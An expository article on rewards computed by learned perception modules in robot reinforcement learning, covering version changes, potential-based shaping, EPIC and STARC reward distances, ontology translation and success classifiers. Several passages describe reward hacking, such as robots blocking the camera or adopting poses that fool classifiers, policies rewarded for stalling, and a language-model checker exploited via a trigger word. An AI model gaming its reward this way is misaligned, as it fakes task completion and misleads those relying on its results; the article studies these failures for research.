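# Rewards computed by learned perception modules, and what happens when those modules are retrained

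## How a learned perception module becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, the result receives a numerical rating called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the machine to make highly rated behaviour more frequent. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Folding towels has no built-in score, so engineers often train a neural network to rate camera images of a robot's attempt. Such a network is a perception module, a trained network that turns camera images or other raw input into features, labels or scores. Engineers retrain these modules from time to time, and the companies that sell them withdraw old versions and release new ones. The robot's reward then changes, even though nobody has edited the code that calls the module.

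### Policy, critic and stored experience

The part of a learning system that chooses actions is the policy. At each step it receives an observation (for a robot, typically camera images and joint positions) and outputs an action, after which the world changes and a reward arrives. One recorded attempt at a task, from start to finish, is a rollout. Training aims at the total reward over the rest of the rollout, with later rewards counting for less:

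G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a policy that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours policies that finish quickly.

A single reward at the end of a long rollout leaves open which of the many actions helped. Many systems therefore train a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward follows from a situation or action. Suppose an action earned reward r and led to a new situation s′, where the policy would next choose a′. The critic's training target for that action is

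y = r + γQ(s′, a′),

where Q is the critic's own current estimate. If the rollout ended there, the second term drops out and the target is r alone. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. Because robot time is expensive, many algorithms also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience with its recorded rewards, and train on samples from it again and again.

The critic and the replay buffer both spread a wrong reward beyond the moment that produced it. If the perception module reports success on a frame where the task is unfinished, the system records a reward of 1 and ends the rollout. The critic's target for the last action is then 1. Once the critic has learned that value, the target for the action before it is 0.99, and for the one before that about 0.98, until the critic assigns high value to a whole path towards the false success. The replay buffer keeps the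 false reward and feeds it into later updates.

### Why robots seldom have a ready-made reward

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether a cup is standing on its saucer. That is a ground-truth reward, one that rests on a trusted measurement of the outcome. Outside simulators, somebody has to build the measurement. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, lists what robot laboratories had resorted to: thermal cameras to follow fluids, purpose-built vision systems to track objects, and new instrumentation for every new task. Singh also tried a simpler substitute on a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box, a hand-written reward that measured only how close the gripper was to its goal position. The robot moved its gripper there in a straight line and failed, because a straight-line motion can't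 drape the cloth.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that rewards computed directly from the state of the world work well in simulators and instrumented set-ups, but that in open scenes the necessary variables still tend to be noisy, incomplete or unavailable. Hand-written rewards also cover only one task at a time, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effort of writing them grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. For some jobs, even perfect sensors would not help, because it is unclear what the reward function should be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for a robot that assists people around the house.

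Engineers can train a network to compute a reward from examples instead of writing a formula for it. People collect images of finished and unfinished tasks, or say which of two attempts they prefer, and the network generalises from these examples. The resulting reward is an estimate, and engineers can trust it only on inputs that resemble the training data.

### One camera frame, from pixels to reward

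It helps to write the learned reward as two functions, one inside the other:

r(x) = g(f(x)).

Here x is the module's input, such as a camera frame and a written task description. The encoder f turns x into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The reward head g, a small function, turns the embedding into a reward.

The reward in *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) has two clearly separate parts, a general-purpose image encoder and a set of layers trained to turn its output into a score. The encoder is DINOv3, a model with 21 million parameters that other researchers had trained for general use, not specifically for robots. Krack and colleagues kept its weights frozen. It divides a camera frame of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The first trained layer compresses each patch description from 384 numbers to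 4. A small network then merges the results from two camera views and narrows them through layers of 4,096, 512, 64 and 8 numbers to a single score. A second frozen encoder turns the written goal, such as "open the drawer", into an embedding that rescales and shifts the numbers in the first three of those layers, so the same frame can score high for one instruction and low for another.

If the encoder f gives two situations the same embedding, f(x) = f(x′), they receive the same reward, r(x) = r(x′), however the head g is trained. For example, a drawer whose latch has not caught may look exactly like one that is properly shut, and both would then receive the same reward. Krack and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for camera images in general, noting that identical images receive identical rewards even when they hide part of the relevant state.

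One more rule, which can count as part of g, turns the score into the reward the policy receives. Singh describes using a success probability directly as the reward. Krack and colleagues kept a separate yes-or-no success signal and added to it the discounted change in their score from one step to the next. Others set a threshold and give a reward of 1 only when the score is above it. The choice of rule matters when scores change. If every score rises by 0.05, the rankings stay the same, but some failed rollouts can cross the threshold and receive a reward.

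### Three families of learned reward

A reward model is any trained network whose output is used as reward. Liang and colleagues sort 114 reward models for robotics into five groups by the question the output is used to answer. A coarser division is enough to trace the effects of a version change, which is any retraining, fine-tuning or replacement of a network that the reward depends on.

A success classifier outputs the probability that an image or video shows the task completed. Singh's robots learned from one, with pictures of the desired outcome as its positive examples (how such classifiers learn, and fail, is the matter of *Success classifiers trained on images of the finished task*). A vision-language scorer rates images or video against a written task description. *RoboReward* (2026) is an example: its models watch a whole rollout and grade it from 1 to 5. The third family learns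 from judgements or preferences. People, or a model in their place, compare two attempts A and B, and training fits scores s so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Freeform Preference Learning, a method in Liang and colleagues' survey, fits its reward to comparisons that annotators make using a criterion they state in ordinary language.

These categories overlap. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a success detector built from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, with a frozen vision encoder and small trainable additions to the language part, which fits both the first and second descriptions. Some vision-language scorers have no separate reward head. In *Large Reward Models*, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), the model writes its verdict as text, and a fixed parser converts the text into a number. Nearly everything that matters is then inside the large network, and the line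 between f and g is partly a matter of convention.

The meaning of the module's output matters more than its architecture. A score of 0.9 from a success classifier is a probability, while the same score from a progress model may mean that the task is nine-tenths done. A single score from a preference model means nothing on its own, because the formula above contains only the difference between two scores, and adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Two versions of a reward can have the same name and range but measure different things.

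### Four ways the reward can change while its code stays the same

Engineers may retrain the encoder f or the head g, or the provider may replace the model. The scenes in front of the camera may also change, so that the same network makes different errors.

Retraining the encoder is the riskiest of these changes for a head that stays in place. Suppose a simple head computes a weighted sum of the embedding, g(f(x)) = w·f(x), and the new encoder produces the old embeddings rotated by Q, so that f′(x) = Qf(x). The rotation loses no information, but w·Qf(x) generally differs from w·f(x), so the old head's scores are meaningless until someone refits it. In this artificial case, the weights Qw restore the old reward exactly. Real retraining also changes which differences between images the embedding preserves, so there may be no head that recovers the old reward.

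If only the head changes, as it would if Krack and colleagues ran their training again on new data, the damage is more limited. Situations that shared an embedding before still share one, and engineers who stored the embeddings can rescore old experience without the original images. One project can contain both kinds of update, so it helps to check which one took place. Wu and colleagues derived three rewards from the same vision-language model. For two of them, they trained small add-on weights and left the original network frozen. For the third, which estimates progress, they retrained the vision encoder as well.

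When engineers use a provider's perception module, the provider decides when to replace it. Google offers a vision-language model for robots whose uses include detecting success and tracking progress. A dated entry in techdevnotes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026) records that the preview of version 1.6 would shut down on 31 August 2026 and that users should move to version 2. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* page tells users of the old version to change the model name in their calls. This is a very small edit, but the encoder and head may both be new. Users also can't always go back to check the old model. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, retirement on that platform permanently deactivates a model, and requests for it typically return an error. Anyone who wants to compare old and new scores after a model is retired must have saved the old scores beforehand.

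Unlike new weights or a new model, which change the function r, a change of scene such as new lighting changes only the inputs x, but the rewards still go wrong. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of robot arm on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector, with a controlled shift in illumination. After the shift, a success classifier that had been trained beforehand and then frozen agreed poorly with human confirmations of success, and its errors passed into the stored rewards and the critic's targets.

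The robot can cause such a change itself, because an improving policy reaches situations that earlier versions never did. The clearest figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score language models' answers during training. One checker rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. A fixed classifier may well miss more of a stronger robot policy's failures in the same way, though these figures concern text.

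Perception modules are often retrained because the scenes have changed, so the effects of the new scenes and the retraining are easy to confuse. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues updated their classifier after the lighting shifted, so both x and r differed from before. If the robot then behaves differently, its behaviour alone doesn't show which change is responsible. Scoring the same old recordings with both versions of the classifier isolates the change in r.

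### Reward hacking and random error

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward from a flawed reward function without doing the intended task. Singh shows a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved into a peculiar position that the classifier's negative examples did not cover, and the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from loopholes in the environment, such as a bug in a simulator, but says the border is fuzzy. The problems with learned perception modules are mostly flaws in the reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite an older case in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. This case is near the border, since one could blame the reward model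 or the position of the camera.

Skalse and colleagues also give a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the learned one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a move which looks like an improvement by the learned reward is a loss by the true one. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms, whose reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the policy may choose at random among actions in any proportion, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. An imperfect learned reward is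 therefore practically always hackable in principle, and it remains to find out whether training gets there.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome, as when a policy optimised for the learned reward ends up with less true reward than the base policy. This definition is easier to apply, but it misses some cases. If a robot goes from 20 per cent real successes to 40 per cent real and 40 per cent faked ones, the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking because the robot has improved on its starting point, even though half of its rewarded rollouts are faked.

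Every learned reward makes mistakes, and most mistakes are not hacks. Gupta and Joshi draw the line by asking what the error depends on. Let a checker accept failures at random with probability ρ⁺ and reject successes at random with probability ρ⁻. A failure then earns ρ⁺ on average, a success earns 1 − ρ⁻, and the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a classifier randomly rewards 10 per cent of failures (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and misses 20 per cent of successes (ρ⁻ = 0.2), success still earns 0.8 on average and failure 0.1. The reward signal is weaker but still favours success, and no behaviour can make a failure more likely to be rewarded. A systematic error depends on some property of the behaviour, which a policy can learn to produce. For example, two success classifiers could have the same measured accuracy and each accept 5 per cent of the failed rollouts in a test set, one at random and the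 other whenever the gripper hides the object. A policy trained against the second can learn to hide the object every time.

Experiments with language models support the distinction between random and systematic error. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85 with clean rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 with a clean checker. Random error can still do harm, and a different model collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were flipped. A systematic error has to raise the reward reliably to be exploited, since a trigger that worked only half the time was not. The percentages are unlikely to be the same for a robot arm, but the distinction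 still applies because it depends on whether the policy can influence the error, and a robot has a great deal of influence over what its camera records.

A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a new version of a perception module can safely replace the old one. Retraining may remove the error that a policy had learned to exploit but introduce another that no test image reveals. It may also change what the module's score measures without changing its error rate. Any version change therefore requires checking whether a high score still indicates the same outcome.

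## When two versions of a reward ask for the same behaviour

Retraining a reward model almost always changes the numbers it outputs, but many of these changes, such as doubling every reward, make no difference to what a policy should do. Before engineers can separate harmless changes from harmful ones, they have to decide what should stay the same. They may require only that the best policy under the old reward is also the best under the new one, or they may require that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

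*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to care about the whole ranking of outcomes. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while a learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. A robot trained on that reward goes to A, and nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

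### Scaling and potential-based shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected total by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. A second harmless change is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policies stay the same if one adds to the reward a term of the form

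F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. Researchers use it to speed up learning, since the policy receives reward for progress along the way when the potential rises towards the goal.

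The proof is short. Over a rollout that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. If the rollout stops after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains. This term depends on the policy, so engineers have to set the potential to zero at the end of a rollout to remove it.

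Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a failure that the formula prevents. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each move has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, somebody adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, looping forever is better than reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 from one position to the next adds the same bonus for moving forward but subtracts it for moving back, so the loop's total reward is −2, as it was before the bonus was added. Designers made this mistake in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

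Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that a change without this form, other than positive scaling, can make the best policy worse in some environment. We therefore can't call such a change harmless without knowing something about the environment.

Krack and colleagues combine a success signal with the discounted change in a learned score to reward their robot, in effect using the score as a potential. If they retrained the scorer and left the success signal alone, the best policy would stay the same however poor the new scores were, provided the leftover term at the end of the rollout was zero. Learning might become much slower, though. If a design instead uses the score itself as the reward on every frame, retraining the scorer can change the best policy.

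### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential, which is not what a retrained scorer provides. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change while the policy is learning. They write

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, t₀). Other researchers had held that a policy could not settle until its potential did. Devlin and Kudenko's proof removes that requirement, and they demonstrated the point with random potentials that never stabilised.

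The guarantee holds only if the reward for leaving a frame subtracts the score that frame received when the robot reached it, which is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose the scorer gave a frame 0.4 on arrival, and engineers then switched to a version that gives it 0.7. The reward for the next step must still subtract 0.4. If the program rescores the frame and subtracts 0.7, the policy loses 0.3 of reward (before discounting), and nothing later cancels the loss. The two versions will disagree by different amounts on different frames, so these uncancelled losses or gains can favour one behaviour over another.

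Devlin and Kudenko's result also covers only what the agent eventually learns. They show that a changing potential can temporarily alter which action looks best to the agent, and therefore what it explores. This could matter a good deal on a real robot, which makes far fewer attempts than the theory assumes.

### A uniform shift can teach a robot to wait

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged in tasks that never end. Gleave and colleagues state this result for such tasks, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists shift, along with scaling and shaping, as a change that preserves policies. But robot tasks usually end on success, and in those tasks adding a constant can drastically change which policies are best.

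Take a success classifier whose output serves directly as the reward. A finished frame pays 1 and ends the rollout, an unfinished frame pays 0, and γ is 0.99. A policy that finishes after n unfinished frames earns 0.99ⁿ, so it should hurry. Engineers now retrain the classifier and every score rises by 0.05. The new version separates finished from unfinished frames exactly as well as the old one did. But each unfinished frame now pays 0.05, and a robot that never finishes earns

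0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.99² + … = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5.

A policy that finishes after n unfinished frames earns 5 − 3.95 × 0.99ⁿ, which is 1.05 if it finishes at once and rises with every frame of delay.

| Unfinished frames before success | Total under the old version | Total under the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.55 |
| never finishes | 0 | 5.00 |

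Waiting forever beats finishing at once when the shift c satisfies c/0.01 > 1 + c. This holds for any shift above about 0.0101, so even 0.05 is more than enough. A time limit changes the best policy but doesn't repair the reward. If rollouts stop after 200 frames and the shift is 0.05, the robot does best to hold the task just short of completion and finish on the last frame, for a total of about 4.47. A threshold gives better protection, because waiting is then rewarded only if some unfinished frames score above it.

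In the shaping formula, a potential of −5 in every unfinished situation adds 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 to each step between them, which is the same as the shift. The potential after the end has to be zero, so the formula also adds 5 to the last step. The shift would therefore be harmless if the reward for success were 6. A policy would then earn 5 + 0.99ⁿ, and finishing sooner would again earn more. The retrained classifier gives 1.05 for success, which is 4.95 too little. This shortfall equals the value of all the future rewards that the robot gives up by finishing.

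### EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping and scale

In practice, retraining never yields an exact multiple of the old reward plus a perfect potential, so engineers need to know how far two versions are from equivalence. Subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't measure this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart numerically, even though they rank policies alike. A very small reward and its negative are nearly equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

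Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which one can compute without training a policy. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for situations and actions sampled at random, and E is the average over them. If somebody has added a potential, the reward for leaving s goes down by Φ(s), but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, and the two effects cancel. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into

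D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent in this sense and 1 for exact opposites. Because EPIC discards constants, it can miss the difference between the two classifiers above. If the comparison includes only steps within rollouts, the distance between them is exactly 0, although one trains a robot to finish and the other trains it to wait. Including the time after a rollout ends as a separate state, in which both versions give a reward of 0, fixes this because the difference between the versions is then no longer a constant.

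What EPIC guarantees is a limit on regret, the reward that a policy loses by having trained on the wrong version. Judged by reward R_A, the best policy for R_B falls short of the best policy for R_A by at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward and K how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. No transition may occur under either policy more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is already 1,600 before K and the size of the reward come in, so the bound says little about a distance of, for example, 0.05. It is useful mainly as a proof that regret shrinks to nothing as the distance does, even in environments that nobody has tested.

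### STARC, a distance tied to one environment

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that would be zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. In a fixed environment, two rewards do so if and only if they differ by no more than positive scaling, potential shaping and a redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that leaves the average unchanged. For example, if a grasp holds half the time, a reward of 1 when it holds and 0 when it slips has the same average as a reward of 0.5 either way, but the EPIC distance between these two rewards is not zero.

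STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove this kind of difference too. One member first replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the total reward that some fixed reference policy can expect from a situation, and the average runs over the results that the action really has in that environment. The formula gives the advantage of taking action a first over simply following the reference policy. STARC then divides each result by its overall size, which removes scale, and measures how far apart the two are.

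The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. Write J₁(π) for the total that policy π can expect under the first version. Whenever the second version prefers π₂ to π₁ or is indifferent between them,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where d is the STARC distance and U a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. This covers any move between policies, so it also applies to a half-trained robot that never reaches the optimum. There is a matching lower bound as well. For any two versions, some move that looks acceptable under the second loses at least a fixed multiple of the same quantity under the first. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

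Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for measuring regret against the numerical size of the reward. That size can be enormous while all policies earn nearly the same total, so losing almost the whole difference between the best and worst policies can still look small. They also prove that some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance although they rank policies alike in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had anticipated part of this, observing that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments at once, because all policies earn the same in a world where the next situation is random whatever the agent does. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment. STARC is probably more useful for a laboratory with one robot in one unchanging cell, and EPIC has the advantage if the robot will work in places nobody has modelled yet.

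In small random environments, STARC also predicted regret better than EPIC, with a correlation of 0.856 compared with 0.778 across 49,152 pairs of rewards. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. A reward that differed from the original only by shaping had a true distance of 0 but an estimated distance of about 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The order is right, but someone who computed a distance of 0.9 between two versions of a classifier could not tell from that number whether anything had changed. They would also need distances for comparison cases, including one pair known to be equivalent.

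### How the choice of test data can mislead

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to defeat EPIC, their method for measuring the distance between rewards. In their maze, a point has to travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On rollouts of an expert policy, which never goes near that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the sampling error from comparing the true reward with itself. On random rollouts it was 0.017, lower than the 0.036 for an ordinary learned reward that produced near-perfect policies. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 with the true reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

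Ordinary accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. A new classifier that mistakes one rare gripper pose for success may have an error rate of only 0.01 per cent on a test set, yet a policy that learns the pose triggers the error in every rollout. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that a test set can validate a learned reward only on the distribution the test set came from, and that optimising the reward necessarily moves the policy away from that distribution. Low prediction error therefore can't guarantee a good policy, however large the test set is.

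Wider data doesn't fully solve the problem either. EPIC's first step samples situations independently, so it may compute the reward for a gripper that jumps across the table in one timestep. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. A neural network will output some number for an impossible jump, and two good versions may well output different numbers. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but someone must still judge what is plausible for a policy that does not exist yet.

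A reward's training history can also hide its faults. Two of the learned rewards in the maze experiment were each trained alongside a policy, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure and study it in separate experiments. After a version change, an existing robot's continued good performance is therefore weak evidence about the new reward, because the robot may not have visited the places where that reward is wrong.

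Conversely, a reward model's outputs can change greatly while the behaviour they produce stays nearly the same. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on images of a small grid where an agent has to reach and cover a goal block. The model learned a shortcut, outputting 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they added a second block, which stayed in view after the agent had covered the first, the outputs became about 0 at the goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on the model still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still gave the highest reward available. But if the grid also contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, a case the paper considers hypothetically, this reward would send the agent straight to that object.

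Michaud and colleagues also note that EPIC is of little use for judging accuracy without a true reward to compare with. Comparing two versions of a module needs no true reward, and the same approach works for rewards computed by image-text models (see *Image-text similarity as reward, and the choice of encoder*). However, this comparison measures only agreement. Two versions trained on the same images may share a blind spot, and the distance between them will then be small.

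### When the new module divides the world differently

All of this assumes that both versions score the same situations. A new module may instead bring new categories, which leave the old reward undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for an artificial agent that replaces its own model of the world. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in such a model. A programmer might define an agent's goal as keeping a room at some temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. A reward head fitted to one encoder is in much the same position when engineers install another, although the paper is not about robot rewards.

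One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal directly on the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world. Any input signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead, as a robot might by blocking its own camera.

His own proposal is to translate. A map φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the new value of a state is the average of the old values:

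U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the original model. The predicted sensor readings should match too. A search program adjusts the maps to make the mismatch as small as it can.

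He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the ends to the ends and the second and fourth new cells to the two old inner cells. It split the middle cell about evenly between those two inner cells. The translated goal gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, which is what most people would expect.

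The example works because the goal is in a cell that the sensors can identify. Suppose the agent had valued the third of the four old cells. The fourth new cell would then be worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent can't stand still in an inner cell, so it has to step back and forth. In the old corridor, it would do equally well stepping between cells two and three or between three and four. In the new one, the translation creates a preference for stepping between the middle cell and the fourth, which earns about 0.75 per move on average, over stepping between the fourth and the right-hand end, which earns 0.5.

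Sometimes a goal has no unique translation. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the two models' structure, not on the names of their states. If an old model contains two mugs that look alike and respond alike to every action, a map that swaps them fits just as well as one that doesn't, so the goal of fetching the first mug has two equally good translations. Even in the corridor, the search stopped at several different local optima. De Blanc offered the method as a starting point. He calls it ad hoc and says that it covers only models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones.

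Unlike de Blanc's agent, engineers who replace a perception module can run both the old and new modules on the same stored frames and count how often each new category coincides with each old one. If every new category falls wholly inside an old one, the old reward carries over exactly, with each new category taking the value of the old one that contains it. But an exact translation may be undesirable, because it preserves errors that the new module could fix. For example, if the old module labelled every closed drawer "shut" and the new one can tell whether the latch has caught, the translated reward is still 1 in both cases.

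If the new module merges categories that used to earn different rewards, no translation exists. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine the effects of finer and coarser embeddings on reward models that score language models' answers. A finer embedding lets the reward model score more answers separately but exposes disagreements. In their example, annotators taken together prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by two to one. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. A coarser embedding that merges the first and third answers hides the cycle but ignores a real preference between them. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit. A robot reward trained on the pooled preferences of several people could have the same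 problem, though the paper's data contained no robots.

The difficult case in practice is a new category that straddles two old ones. For example, the old module might have only "open", with reward 0, and "shut", with reward 1, while the new one adds "ajar". If the old module labelled 60 per cent of the stored ajar frames as shut, averaging gives "ajar" a reward of 0.6, but a different collection of frames might give 0.3. With either value, the robot is again rewarded for waiting. If only "shut" ends the rollout, holding the drawer ajar forever earns 0.6/0.01 = 60, while closing it earns 1. Somebody has to choose the reward for "ajar", because the old reward doesn't determine it.

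## Success classifiers trained on images of the finished task

The simplest way to specify which outcomes to reward is to photograph them. Researchers soon found that policies learn to produce images that classifiers trained on such photographs wrongly label as successes. Several of the remedies tried from 2018 onwards retrain the classifier while the policy is still learning, so the reward keeps changing. Some of the strongest recent robot systems use a frozen classifier again, but one trained on more carefully chosen images.

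### From photographs to a reward

The basic recipe appears in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). A user collects images and gives each a label y, which is 1 if the task is finished and 0 if it isn't. A network outputs a success probability p(s) for each image s, and training adjusts the network to minimise the sum over all images of

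−y log p(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(s)).

An image of the finished task adds 0.11 to the classifier's summed cross-entropy loss if the network gives it a success probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the network gives it 0.1. After training, the classifier scores each frame s from the robot's camera, and the policy receives log p(s) as its reward, where p(s) is the classifier's probability that the frame shows the finished task.

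When the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, a frame with probability 1 earns 0, one with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.61. Every unfinished frame therefore lowers the total reward, and the robot can't gain by waiting as it could when the probability itself was the reward. If a retrained classifier halves every probability, each frame loses a further 0.69, which doesn't change how rollouts rank if they all have the same length. If a rollout can end early, though, the robot may gain by ending it quickly, even through failure.

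The classifier's log-probability of success often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the policy some guidance. But the predicted probability can also jump abruptly from near 0 to near 1. Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier's output by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. This greatly improved performance on two of their three simulated tasks and slightly reduced it on the third.

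Adding up log p(s) over a rollout favours policies that stay near the goal at every step. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) also derives an objective that requires success at least once. The paper compares the two objectives on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, using hand-written probabilities. The average distance from the target was about the same, but the closest approach was 0.25 when success was required only once and 0.36 when it was required throughout. The same classifier can therefore produce different behaviour depending on how the reward uses its output.

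### How policies exploit a frozen classifier

A policy moves towards whichever reachable frames score highest, even if they are unlike any in the classifier's training set. According to Singh and colleagues, preventing the policy from exploiting the classifier would require negative examples that cover the whole range of possible situations, which nobody can collect in advance.

Fu and colleagues trained a classifier once, on equal numbers of success states and states reached by a random policy, and used it to reward a simulated four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal. Policies ended an average of 2.71 metres away with one form of the reward and 3.93 metres away, farther than they had started, with the other. The task was hard even with a true yes-or-no reward, which left policies 1.61 and 1.01 metres away. Singh and colleagues tested a frozen classifier on a real arm, with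 three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into a gap on a shelf. The arm failed all ten trials of each task.

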